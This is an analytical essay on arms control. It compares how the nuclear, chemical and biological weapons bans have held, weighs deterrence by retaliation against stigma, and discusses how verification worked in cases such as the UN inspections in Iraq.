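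The chemical ban looks considerably better when compared like for like with the nuclear record. Only one of the ten states that built nuclear weapons has given them all up. Eight members of the CWC declared chemical stockpiles, and there is no good evidence that five of them (Albania, India, Iraq, South Korea and the United States) secretly kept an arsenal. Iraq is a doubtful success, since UN inspectors had disarmed it after a war, long before it joined the CWC. Excluding Iraq leaves four of seven, which is still far better than one in ten.

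The restraint on using nuclear weapons, however, has probably been tested harder than the restraint on using biological ones. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using its own. In all three wars, the enemy had no nuclear weapons. No army is known to have been close to losing a war while holding a reliable biological weapon.

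The three records are not fully independent, because nuclear weapons made it easier for the great powers to give up biological and chemical ones. The two bans may therefore have succeeded partly because states kept a more powerful weapon. If so, the bans are weaker evidence of what would happen if states had to give up their most powerful weapon.

### What eighty-one years can prove

A yearly risk of 1 per cent would fit the nuclear record comfortably, and so would some much higher figures. To see how high the risk could have been, suppose that every year carried the same chance *p* of nuclear use and that no year affected any other. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through eighty-one years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself eighty-one times:

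(1 − *p*)^81

If *p* is 3.6 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent. If the risk were any higher, a record as clean as the real one would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. So, at 95 per cent confidence, the yearly risk was no more than about 3.6 per cent.

The nuclear record is only weakly reassuring, because it fits an annual risk of attack of 3.6 per cent. At that rate, at least one nuclear attack would be more likely than not within nineteen years and about 97 per cent likely within a century. The record also fits a risk of practically zero, so it does not show whether deterrence is very safe or the world has been lucky.

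The figure of 3.6 per cent is an upper limit, not a best guess, which would require an assumption about which risks were plausible to begin with. If someone in 1945 had thought every value of *p* from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, eighty-one years without use should have lowered their estimate for the next year to about 1.2 per cent. They would also put the chance of at least one use over the next hundred years at 55 per cent. That starting assumption is too pessimistic, since few people would think a risk of 90 per cent a year as likely as a risk of 1 per cent, and a more sensible one would give lower estimates. But with so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption.

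The model is also crude because it gives every year the same risk. In 1946 one country had a handful of bombs, and in October 1962 two countries were close to war. If nearly all the danger lay in ten serious crises, surviving all ten would still be consistent, at the same confidence level, with a risk as high as about 26 per cent in each. The quiet years in between would add almost nothing to the evidence.

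The years were also not independent of one another. Every year without nuclear use may make it harder for a leader to be the first to break the habit, in which case the risk has been falling. Weisiger points to an effect in the opposite direction. The Cuban crisis frightened governments into negotiating, and the longer they live with nuclear weapons that nobody uses, the harder it becomes to worry them enough to negotiate again. A long run of safe years could therefore make later ones somewhat less safe.

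The nuclear record is also subject to survivorship bias. A full-scale nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record, so anyone able to study it was likely to find that no such war had happened. This bias matters less for smaller attacks. Plenty of people would have survived to record a single bomb on a battlefield, and no such attack has been recorded.

Outside investigators found good evidence of chemical weapons use in about twenty of the eighty-one years since Nagasaki, or roughly one year in four, counting only the wars in Yemen, Iran, Syria and Ukraine. The evidence from Ukraine concerns only tear gas.

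The three weapons compared here differ in so many ways at once that three cases can't show which difference mattered. A larger sample of arms control agreements would be less relevant. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Most of them concern things like troop movements and demilitarised zones, and states only sign agreements they are prepared to consider. A high rate of compliance across all 225 would therefore be weak evidence about weapons that states badly want.

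### The programmes nobody has found

Counts of nuclear attacks are complete because nobody could hide an attack on a city, but counts of secret weapons programmes omit any that haven't been discovered. In 1985, judging the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by proven violations would have suggested full compliance, even though Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, employed tens of thousands of people at the time.

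Syria made the figures misleading in the same way. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, Syria's declared chemical weapons programme was thought to have been eliminated by 2016. Some OPCW staff already had doubts, but a simple count of destroyed stockpiles would have included Syria among the successes until Assad fell.

The size of this bias depends on how often outsiders find out. Four known programmes imply about eight in total if outsiders eventually discover half of them, and about twenty if they discover one in five. Nobody knows the real fraction, because nobody knows how many programmes remain undiscovered. Recent years look especially clean because discovery can take a long time. The BWC had been in force for fourteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik defected, so a programme that began in 2015 might well be unknown today.

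False accusations also occur. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but its inspectors then found none. The evidence also failed to support the charge that Soviet allies had attacked people with "yellow rain". Counting every accusation can therefore overstate the number of violations, but counting only proven cases makes the bans look more successful than they are.

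### The case that the bans worked

Admissions and archives show that at least nine states have run biological weapons programmes: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Iraq, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. Several others ran smaller programmes or may have run one. Of the nine, only the Soviet Union and South Africa are known to have worked on these weapons while full members of the BWC. Iraq had signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in Kuwait.

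The current suspects are also few. In its report of April 2025, the US State Department (2025) judged that two states, Russia and North Korea, have offensive programmes and are violating the treaty. It had concerns about two more:

- **Russia.** The department thinks that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It points to continuing renovation at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad, the town formerly called Zagorsk, and to declarations that have never mentioned the military sites. Russia denies having a programme.
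- **North Korea.** The department describes a dedicated national programme. North Korea has submitted one declaration, in 1990, which stated that it had nothing to report.
- **Iran.** The department believes that Iran has not given up the intention to do offensive research, but admits that it has trouble telling some permitted health and defence work from forbidden work. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep the option open.
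- **China.** The department is worried about military research on marine toxins, and has no evidence that China ever got rid of a programme that the department dates from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

China says it complies with the Biological Weapons Convention and never had an active biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The same page reports that China declared in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive chemical programme, and that the OPCW has since carried out more than 500 inspections there. No one has a comparable way to check China's claims about biological weapons.

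These are the findings of one government, which is a rival of all four states and has been wrong before. Even if they are all correct, they amount to two violators and two doubtful cases among 189 members. In 2005, according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department named six states: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Cuba and Syria no longer appear among its biological cases. This may reflect better behaviour, or only more careful intelligence work after the mistake over Iraq.

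Trager argues that a violated ban may still reduce a weapon's influence. A state that has to hide a weapon cannot easily train ordinary troops to use it or display it to enemies, and it cannot threaten anyone with the weapon without revealing that it has it. The Soviet Union spent two decades on biological weapons and got no visible diplomatic benefit from them, while its nuclear missiles shaped its negotiations. Trager also makes the reasonable guess that without the bans, some leaders would have used such weapons more often to shock rivals and frighten their own people.

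Violations have not brought the treaties down either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, observe that Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other states to follow, and that North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons. They also cite the Soviet Union, which broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. That treaty survived, and in 1987 the superpowers agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles. The use of tear gas in Ukraine and the accusations against Sudan have come since the paper was written. These are only two more cases, but they slightly weaken its claim.

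Scharre and Lamberth count the biological and chemical bans among the most successful arms control agreements, alongside the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What the case leaves out

Few states, if any, clearly closed a biological weapons programme because of the BWC. Of the nine with established programmes, six had given theirs up by the time the treaty came into force. Iraq lost its programme after a military defeat, and South Africa's ended along with apartheid. The Soviet Union seems to have destroyed its stocks mainly because it expected chemical weapons inspectors. The treaty may have stopped other states from starting programmes, which would be a larger achievement, though there would be no evidence of it.

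Counting members also makes the bans look more effective than they are. Most of the 189 states in the BWC have never shown any interest in biological weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence that the ban restrains anyone. All three of the treaty's depositaries had run biological weapons programmes, and one of them violated the treaty from the beginning. The compliance rate among states with the means and the motive would be well below 98 per cent, though there are too few of them to say how far below.

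The chemical ban has a similar weakness. Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, even though they are banned and generally thought to have little military use. This suggests that a ban on anything armies badly want would work less well.

Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, accepts that the norm against biological weapons "still matters immensely" but argues that norms alone are not adequate governance. States can use the BWC to condemn a finished weapon, but the design tools, commercial services and research that could lead to one get little scrutiny. Giordano also fears that praising the treaty for outlawing these weapons could help governments get used to being unable to detect them.

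There are probably fewer of these weapons, and they have probably been used less, than if there had been no bans. But a government that relied on the BWC in 1980 to prevent all cheating would have been badly mistaken, even though nearly all members were complying.

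## What states gain from a banned weapon, and what deters them

The simplest explanation of why some states break a ban that most others keep is that they expect to gain by it. A state cheats when

G > *p* × C

where G is what it expects to gain, *p* is the chance that others catch it, and C is the cost of what they would do in response. Cheating can mean building a banned weapon, keeping it or using it.

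The numbers in this table are invented:

| Case | Gain | Chance of being caught | Cost of the response | Chance × cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack on an army that has gas of its own | 10 | 90% | 50 | 45 | The state holds back |
| Gas attack on a village that has none | 10 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | The state attacks |
| Keeping a secret stock | 10 | 10% | 50 | 5 | The state keeps it |

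Better detection would stop the state from keeping the stock, because the expected penalty would exceed the gain once the chance of being caught passed 20 per cent. It would not protect the village, because even certainty about who had attacked would raise the expected penalty only from 4.5 to 5. The villagers need someone willing to punish the attacker, which Iran lacked in the 1980s and Syrian civilians lacked after 2013.

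The rule is crude because governments have to guess all three quantities, and the officials who supply the guesses often have an interest in the answer. It is still useful for asking which quantity mattered most in a particular case.

### Military value and horror

Scharre and Lamberth think that what states gain from a weapon matters most. They argue that states weigh its military value against its "horribleness", which covers the injuries it causes, the harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical weapons on every count, yet states have banned chemical weapons completely while nine states keep nuclear arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth argue that this is because nuclear weapons can decide a war and gas can't. Gas caused less than 1 per cent of the 17 million deaths in the First World War.

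In Scharre and Lamberth's account, a banned weapon can still be useful. An army that expects gas has to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight, so even the threat of gas has military value. If that value were all that counted, far more armies would use gas. They think most armies hold back because of the suffering gas causes and because they fear the victim would retaliate with gas.

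This fear of retaliation can deter states even without a treaty. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after hearing that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* also cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying.

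Military value is hard to test as an explanation for bans, because it is easy to decide afterwards that any weapon states gave up can't have been worth much. Better evidence comes from states whose needs changed. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites research by Horowitz and Narang on states that wanted weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent. Once these states had nuclear weapons, they became much less interested in chemical and biological ones, which were as horrible as before but no longer needed.

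### Why the European powers did not use gas on each other

The Second World War is a hard test for any theory of restraint because the main powers all had gas, were fighting for survival, and were already burning each other's cities.

Leaders in the Second World War took the threat of retaliation into account. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned in a broadcast that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. Hermann Ochsner, a German general who had specialised in chemical warfare, wrote after the war that Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared gas attacks on Germany. By 1944 that fear was well founded, since Allied bombers could reach almost any German city and the German air force could do little in return.

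Part of this fear was mistaken. German chemists had discovered nerve agents much deadlier than anything the Allies had. When Hitler asked in 1943 whether the Allies had them too, Otto Ambros, a chemist who ran much of the German programme, told him that they probably did. The Allies had no nerve agents, but they had plenty of mustard gas to retaliate with.

Unreadiness explains some of the restraint in the early years of the war. Britain had only a small stock of gas in the summer of 1940, and contaminating ground would have done little to help Germany's fast campaigns that year. The German army also depended on horses, and Hermann Göring told his captors that nobody had designed a satisfactory gas mask for them. But both sides had large stocks by 1944, so unreadiness can't explain all of the restraint.

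Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the experience of the First World War, arguing that both sides knew gas would add to the horror without changing the outcome. This may understate what gas could have done at particular moments. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American landings in Normandy, later wrote that his troops could have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach if the Germans had used even a little gas. Germany was facing a disaster that day and still didn't use it, which suggests that it was deterred more by fear of retaliation than by doubts about whether gas would work.

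Leaders differed in their personal aversion to gas. President Roosevelt loathed it and promised in 1943 that the United States would never use it first. Hitler can have had no objection to gas as such, since his government murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with poison gas, though people often attribute his restraint to his own gassing in 1918. Churchill also had few scruples. In June 1940 British commanders proposed using gas against a German landing even if Germany had not used it. One staff officer protested that people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won, but Churchill favoured the plan. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked his military chiefs to consider gassing Germany and called it absurd to bring morality into the matter. They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill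 complained that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time" and gave way.

Because of these episodes, the historian Ulf Schmidt thinks scholars have given Allied leaders too much credit. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes his view that few have acknowledged "how very close Allied forces came" to a full-scale chemical attack.

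Luck also helped prevent gas warfare in the Second World War. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas, in case the Allies needed to retaliate against a gas attack. The gas killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. Either side might have mistaken the accident for the start of gas warfare, but neither did.

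Lamberth and Scharre recount that Britain and Germany both began the Second World War by limiting their bombing to military targets. That restraint ended after German crews who had lost their way bombed central London in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. Both governments feared retaliation for bombing cities as well as for using gas, but Lamberth and Scharre think the restraint on gas held better because "no gas" was a simple line that a pilot was unlikely to cross by mistake.

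Fear of retaliation is probably the best single explanation for why Germany did not use gas in battle, at least from 1942. It explains less about Allied restraint near the end of the war, when Germany could hardly have hit back at American cities and Japan could not have done so at all. American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan planned for November 1945. Roosevelt was dead by then, and Japan surrendered before anyone had to decide whether to use it.

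### The case for stigma

The rival explanation is stigma, whether leaders feel it themselves or fear the disapproval of people whose support they need. In terms of the rule, stigma can increase the loss a state suffers from the response, because other states react more harshly to gas than to shells. It can also reduce the gain, whether or not anyone catches the cheat. Suppose the army in the invented example found gassing a village so repugnant that its gain fell from 10 to 4. The gain would then be less than the expected loss of 4.5, so the army would not gas the village.

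Moral objections to new weapons usually fade as armies get used to them, as happened with bombing from the air, but the objection to gas grew stronger. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price attributes this largely to law. He says each treaty made it harder to reopen the argument about whether gas was crueller than high explosive, until the ban no longer needed a justification. Price himself doesn't think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons.

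Price returned to the subject in 2013, after the sarin attack on Ghouta, in an essay for the political science blog The Duck of Minerva. He argued that a norm can survive violations, and that we should look at how violators justify themselves and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas. About 100,000 deaths in the war had not prompted any outside government to consider intervening, but then one gas attack brought the United States close to air strikes. Neither the number of victims nor the military value of sarin easily explains that reaction.

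The denials are weaker evidence than Price suggests, because a government that merely feared punishment would deny the attacks too. Price also concedes that, before Syria, governments had quietly tolerated gas attacks outside the industrialised world. This weakens Price's argument, because for most of the twentieth century the stigma worked best for people in industrialised countries, which were also the countries best able to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate.

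Nina Tannenwald, another political scientist, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. A taboo, as she uses the word, is absolute, and people take it for granted without calculating. The best evidence for it comes from wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as those in Korea and Vietnam. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. Their complaint is stronger evidence that the taboo existed than speeches in which leaders praise it.

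But Eisenhower and Dulles could evidently consider using nuclear weapons quite calmly, so the taboo was not absolute for them. Besides the stigma, American officials had practical reasons not to use them in Korea. They saw few good targets, wanted to save bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union, and feared Soviet retaliation against American allies.

### Testing the taboo with surveys

Historians can rarely separate a leader's moral reasons from practical ones. Since 2013, political scientists have tried to do so by describing imaginary wars to people and changing one detail at a time.

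In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino had Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, with about the same civilian death toll. When each option had a 90 per cent chance of success, about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, and that people who object do so mostly because they fear setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States.

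*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* describes the harsher scenario that Sagan and Valentino tried next. In 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between continuing an invasion of Iran that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent did when it would kill 2 million.

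Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern:

- Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks*, surveyed four countries in 2022. Israelis were the most willing to support nuclear use and the British the least, with Americans and the French in between. In all four, support depended on how well the weapon worked and how many civilians it killed.
- *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on variations of the Iran scenario with nearly 3,000 Americans. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American soldiers whom people expected to die without one.
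- Joshua Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, found that between 37 and 54 per cent of people in the United States and India supported nuclear strikes, even when a foreign country carried them out.

The Iranians and terrorists in these scenarios had no usable nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues used stronger enemies. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to each judge ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory during a war over Japanese claims. The strikes varied at random in the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). When the nuclear strike had a 95 per cent chance of success and the non-nuclear strike had 65 per cent, people chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

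In that experiment, calling a strike nuclear instead of conventional lowered approval by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Calling it chemical or biological lowered approval by about three-quarters of a point. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered it by only 0.57 points, and improving the odds of success raised it by 0.18. The effect of the weapon's name looks like stigma, because the comparison holds deaths and effectiveness constant.

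Fear of retaliation could still explain some of it. Allison and colleagues discount this because people expected a counterattack after almost any strike, conventional or chemical. But they didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be, and most people would rather face Russian conventional missiles than Russian nuclear ones.

Survey results also differ on which weapon carries more stigma. *The lesser evil?* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2023) found that 2,350 Americans and Britons were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though they correctly judged nuclear weapons more destructive. Respondents associated chemical weapons with terrorists and "rogue states", and nuclear weapons with modern powers. This suggests that the stigma depends as much on who people associate with a weapon as on the harm it does.

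Some people only pretend to disapprove of using chemical weapons. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) used a method that lets people admit to an unpopular opinion without anyone knowing who holds it. They found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misstated their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. This may be evidence that stigma works as a restraint, since it shows social pressure affecting people who don't share the belief.

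People closer to the decision to order a nuclear strike seem more cautious than ordinary citizens. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found American military officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But public opinion can still influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British members of parliament and with British and American government employees. Participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear enemy if they learned that the public supported it.

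Sagan and Valentino tested competing arguments about nuclear use against each other in 2025, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. The precedent argument, that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons, reduced support for a strike and still did so after people had heard the counter-arguments. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. Many people who oppose nuclear use therefore also seem to be thinking about retaliation, but from a future enemy rather than the present one.

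### When the victim cannot hit back

If fear of retaliation restrains states, they should use banned weapons mainly on people who can't retaliate in kind, whereas if stigma restrains them, defenceless targets should be about as safe as strong ones.

The record of chemical attacks supports the view that fear of retaliation deters them. The Ethiopians, the Chinese, the Yemeni royalists, the Iranians, the Kurds and the Syrian rebels all lacked a comparable chemical arsenal when the attacks on them began. Some of the attackers were more careful with stronger enemies. Japan gassed Chinese troops for years but never did anything similar to the Americans. Iraq had chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them on the American-led coalition, whose leaders had threatened terrible consequences. That threat may not fully explain Iraq's restraint, because the Americans had also warned Iraq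 not to burn Kuwait's oil wells, and it burned hundreds of them.

The First World War fits this rule less neatly, since both sides kept using gas even though their enemies retaliated with it. According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies desperate to break the stalemate did not yet know how little they would gain from gas.

Fear of retaliation also can't explain why gas attacks have been so rare. States with chemical weapons have often fought enemies that had none, usually without using lethal gas. The United States used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam but left its nerve agents in storage. Either stigma or the limited usefulness of gas must have protected many people who could not retaliate.

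Nuclear weapons offer better evidence than chemical weapons that stigma restrains states. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had none. Since then, nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons even when losing to non-nuclear enemies. Fear of direct retaliation cannot explain this. Stigma is only part of the explanation, because powerful allies protected some of those enemies and conventional weapons were often good enough. Still, states have shown no comparable restraint in using gas.

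One reason for the difference may be that governments can overlook a small chemical attack but not a nuclear one. A state that used a nuclear weapon, even on a helpless enemy, would have to expect its allies to desert it and its rivals to arm.

### Why secret germ weapons deter badly

Biological weapons are poor deterrents even without a ban. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, so an enemy can hope that the damage will be slight. Retaliation with them might also pass for a natural outbreak, which makes it a much weaker threat than a nuclear missile.

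A ban makes a weapon less useful as a deterrent, because a state has to hide it, and enemies aren't frightened by a weapon they don't know about. Hinting at its existence is risky, as Saddam Hussein discovered. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the 1990s, but Saddam later told an American interrogator that he had been reluctant to let Iran see how weak Iraq was. The doubts this left about Iraq's weapons helped bring about the American invasion of 2003.

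The weapons can also harm their owner, as they did in the accident at Sverdlovsk, and rivals who discover them may start programmes of their own. Secret germs and toxins are better suited to killings a government intends to deny, and South Africa's apartheid-era programme worked largely on poisons for assassins.

These drawbacks deterred governments that had better weapons. Britain abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, after acquiring nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers reasoned similarly in 1969.

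The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so by the same logic it should have lost interest. But its programme does not seem to have been meant as a deterrent, so being useless as one was no reason to end it. The rule also treats a state as a single actor that both receives the gains and bears the risks. In the Soviet Union, the scientists and officers who ran the programme gained money and influence, while the risks fell on the whole country.

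## Detecting violations without exposing secrets

Governments can make cheating riskier by letting foreign inspectors in, but inspectors learn about more than the banned weapon. A team that checks an air base for forbidden missiles also learns how many aircraft fly from it, where the guards stand and how much of the equipment is broken. So even a government that obeys the ban may want to keep inspectors out.

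### How much openness a deal needs

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. Many rivals would be better off if both spent less and kept the same balance of power, but they seldom agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could end that fear by opening its territory to its rival. They built a model to explain why states so often refuse.

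The model has two states, a builder that might acquire a new weapon and a watcher that wants to prevent it. Each round runs as follows:

1. The watcher either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers terms for settling their disputes.
2. The builder decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to accept the terms.
3. If it accepts, the builder decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. The work costs money and may not succeed in that round.
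4. The watcher may discover the work, and is more likely to do so if it has monitors inside.

In a deal, the watcher offers generous terms as long as it sees no sign of cheating. Leaving aside the discount that states apply to future gains, the builder keeps its side of the deal if

[*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *W* − *c*

*s* is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given round, and *m* is the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the largest reward the watcher can offer, *W* is how much better off the builder would be with a finished weapon than if caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of the work. The bracketed part is the chance of losing the reward, because a finished weapon also ends the deal.

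Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 10 per cent, *R* is 10, *W* is 60 and *c* is 1. The right-hand side is then 5, so the watcher needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting unfinished work. If the builder has better engineers and *s* rises to 15 per cent, that chance must be at least about 76 per cent.

Monitoring also helps the watcher to fight. Once it has learned enough about the builder's defences, it may gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so a builder that foresees this will not allow that much monitoring. Suppose this happens when *m*, the watcher's chance of detection, reaches 60 per cent. The builder with ordinary engineers can still have a deal if *m* is between 44 and 60 per cent. The builder with better engineers cannot, because the watcher would need *m* to be above 60 per cent to be reassured. Coe and Vaynman prove in the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is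 So Rare* that no deal exists in such cases. They also show that when both states can arm, a severe conflict between openness and security on either side is enough to prevent agreement.

A surprising result is that if detecting violations didn't expose secrets, there would always be a deal, however tempting the weapon, because the builder could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. States can also do without inspectors if satellites and spies already provide enough information to detect cheating. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s didn't need inspectors because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

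Better procedures can sometimes reduce the access inspectors need to below the most a state can allow without exposing its secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors looking for medium-range missiles be allowed to visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors less access. At one plant they used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

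The BWC does not fit the model easily, because states signed it without a good way to monitor one another. Coe and Vaynman also assume that each state knows what the other stands to gain, but the United States wrongly supposed that Soviet leaders saw as little value in germ weapons as American leaders did.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

The inspectors who went to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War could demand to see any site without notice, which gave them far more access than any arms control treaty provides. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check the biological, chemical and missile work, and left the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

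Iraq accepted because it had just lost a war. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on Saddam Hussein's recordings of his own meetings, explains that disarmament was a condition of the ceasefire, so refusal could have restarted the fighting. Sanctions would also continue until the UN Security Council was satisfied, and Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before the war.

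Even so, the inspectors needed four years to expose the biological programme. Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, along with many of the records, and denied that it had ever had any. When UNSCOM visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, that year, Iraq said it made animal feed. The inspectors later discovered that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, faced with their evidence, Iraq admitted that it had run a biological weapons programme but denied ever putting the agents into weapons.

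That August, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials had to assume he would tell everything. They admitted filling bombs and missile warheads, and directed inspectors to a chicken farm Kamil owned, where they had just locked up boxes of documents for the inspectors to find. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

Coe and Vaynman write that most of Iraq's biological programme came to light only because of Kamil's chance defection. The dates suggest that the inspectors deserve more credit, since Iraq admitted the programme a month before he left. His defection mainly exposed how far it had gone. Inspectors can therefore uncover a hidden biological programme without a defector, at least if they can stay for years, go anywhere and compare a plant's stated purpose with its purchases. But getting that access took a military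 defeat, sanctions and a united Security Council, and no government has accepted anything similar by choice.

Coe and Vaynman regard Iraq's continued clashes with inspectors after 1995 as strong evidence for their model. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security service that had concealed such work. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same service guarded him. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and the recordings include worried discussions of what such visits might reveal.

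*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on Saddam's belief that cooperation would never be rewarded. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had reason to think so. In 1997 US secretary of state Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons, and a 1998 law made removing Saddam American policy. The chapter accepts that fear for the regime's safety also mattered, but mainly from about 1998. Both works reject the idea that he was mainly trying to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons, despite what he told his American interrogator.

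Both explanations are probably right, and both fit the same formula. If the reward *R* is close to zero, no amount of monitoring will make a tempting weapon unattractive. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not put Saddam's security at risk, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive ones and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their claim seems too strong, because Washington was offering so little in return.

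Iraq ended its cooperation in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. Saddam did not readmit inspectors until 2002. There was very little left to find in Iraq by 1998, but Iraq could not prove this because it had destroyed the records too. A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq's admissions in 1995 had strengthened the Western view of it as a skilful deceiver.

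After the invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and established that the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman cite this search against scholars who think that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had ended its weapons programs. Enough openness can settle the question, but in this case it came from a military occupation.

### Sorting technologies by what inspectors would see

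The minimum transparency needed to detect violations, and the maximum a state can allow without exposing its secrets, depend partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that being dual use matters less than people think, because nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology. The paper sorts technologies by two other properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by whether the two versions look different, come from different production processes and appear in different places, and by how long it would take to convert one into the other. Distinguishability is high for a battleship and low for a small drone. When it is low, an observer has to do more monitoring.

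Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread further. They score military and civilian integration separately. When integration is high, a state can tolerate less monitoring because an inspection would reveal more.

Combining the two properties gives four cells:

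| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Best prospects for agreement. Example: long-range rockets since 1970. | Modest prospects, usually with intrusive inspection of a narrow activity. Examples: nuclear and chemical technology. |
| High integration | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or on limited inspection. Examples: warships, tanks and aircraft. | Worst prospects, a "dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and biotechnology since 1953. |

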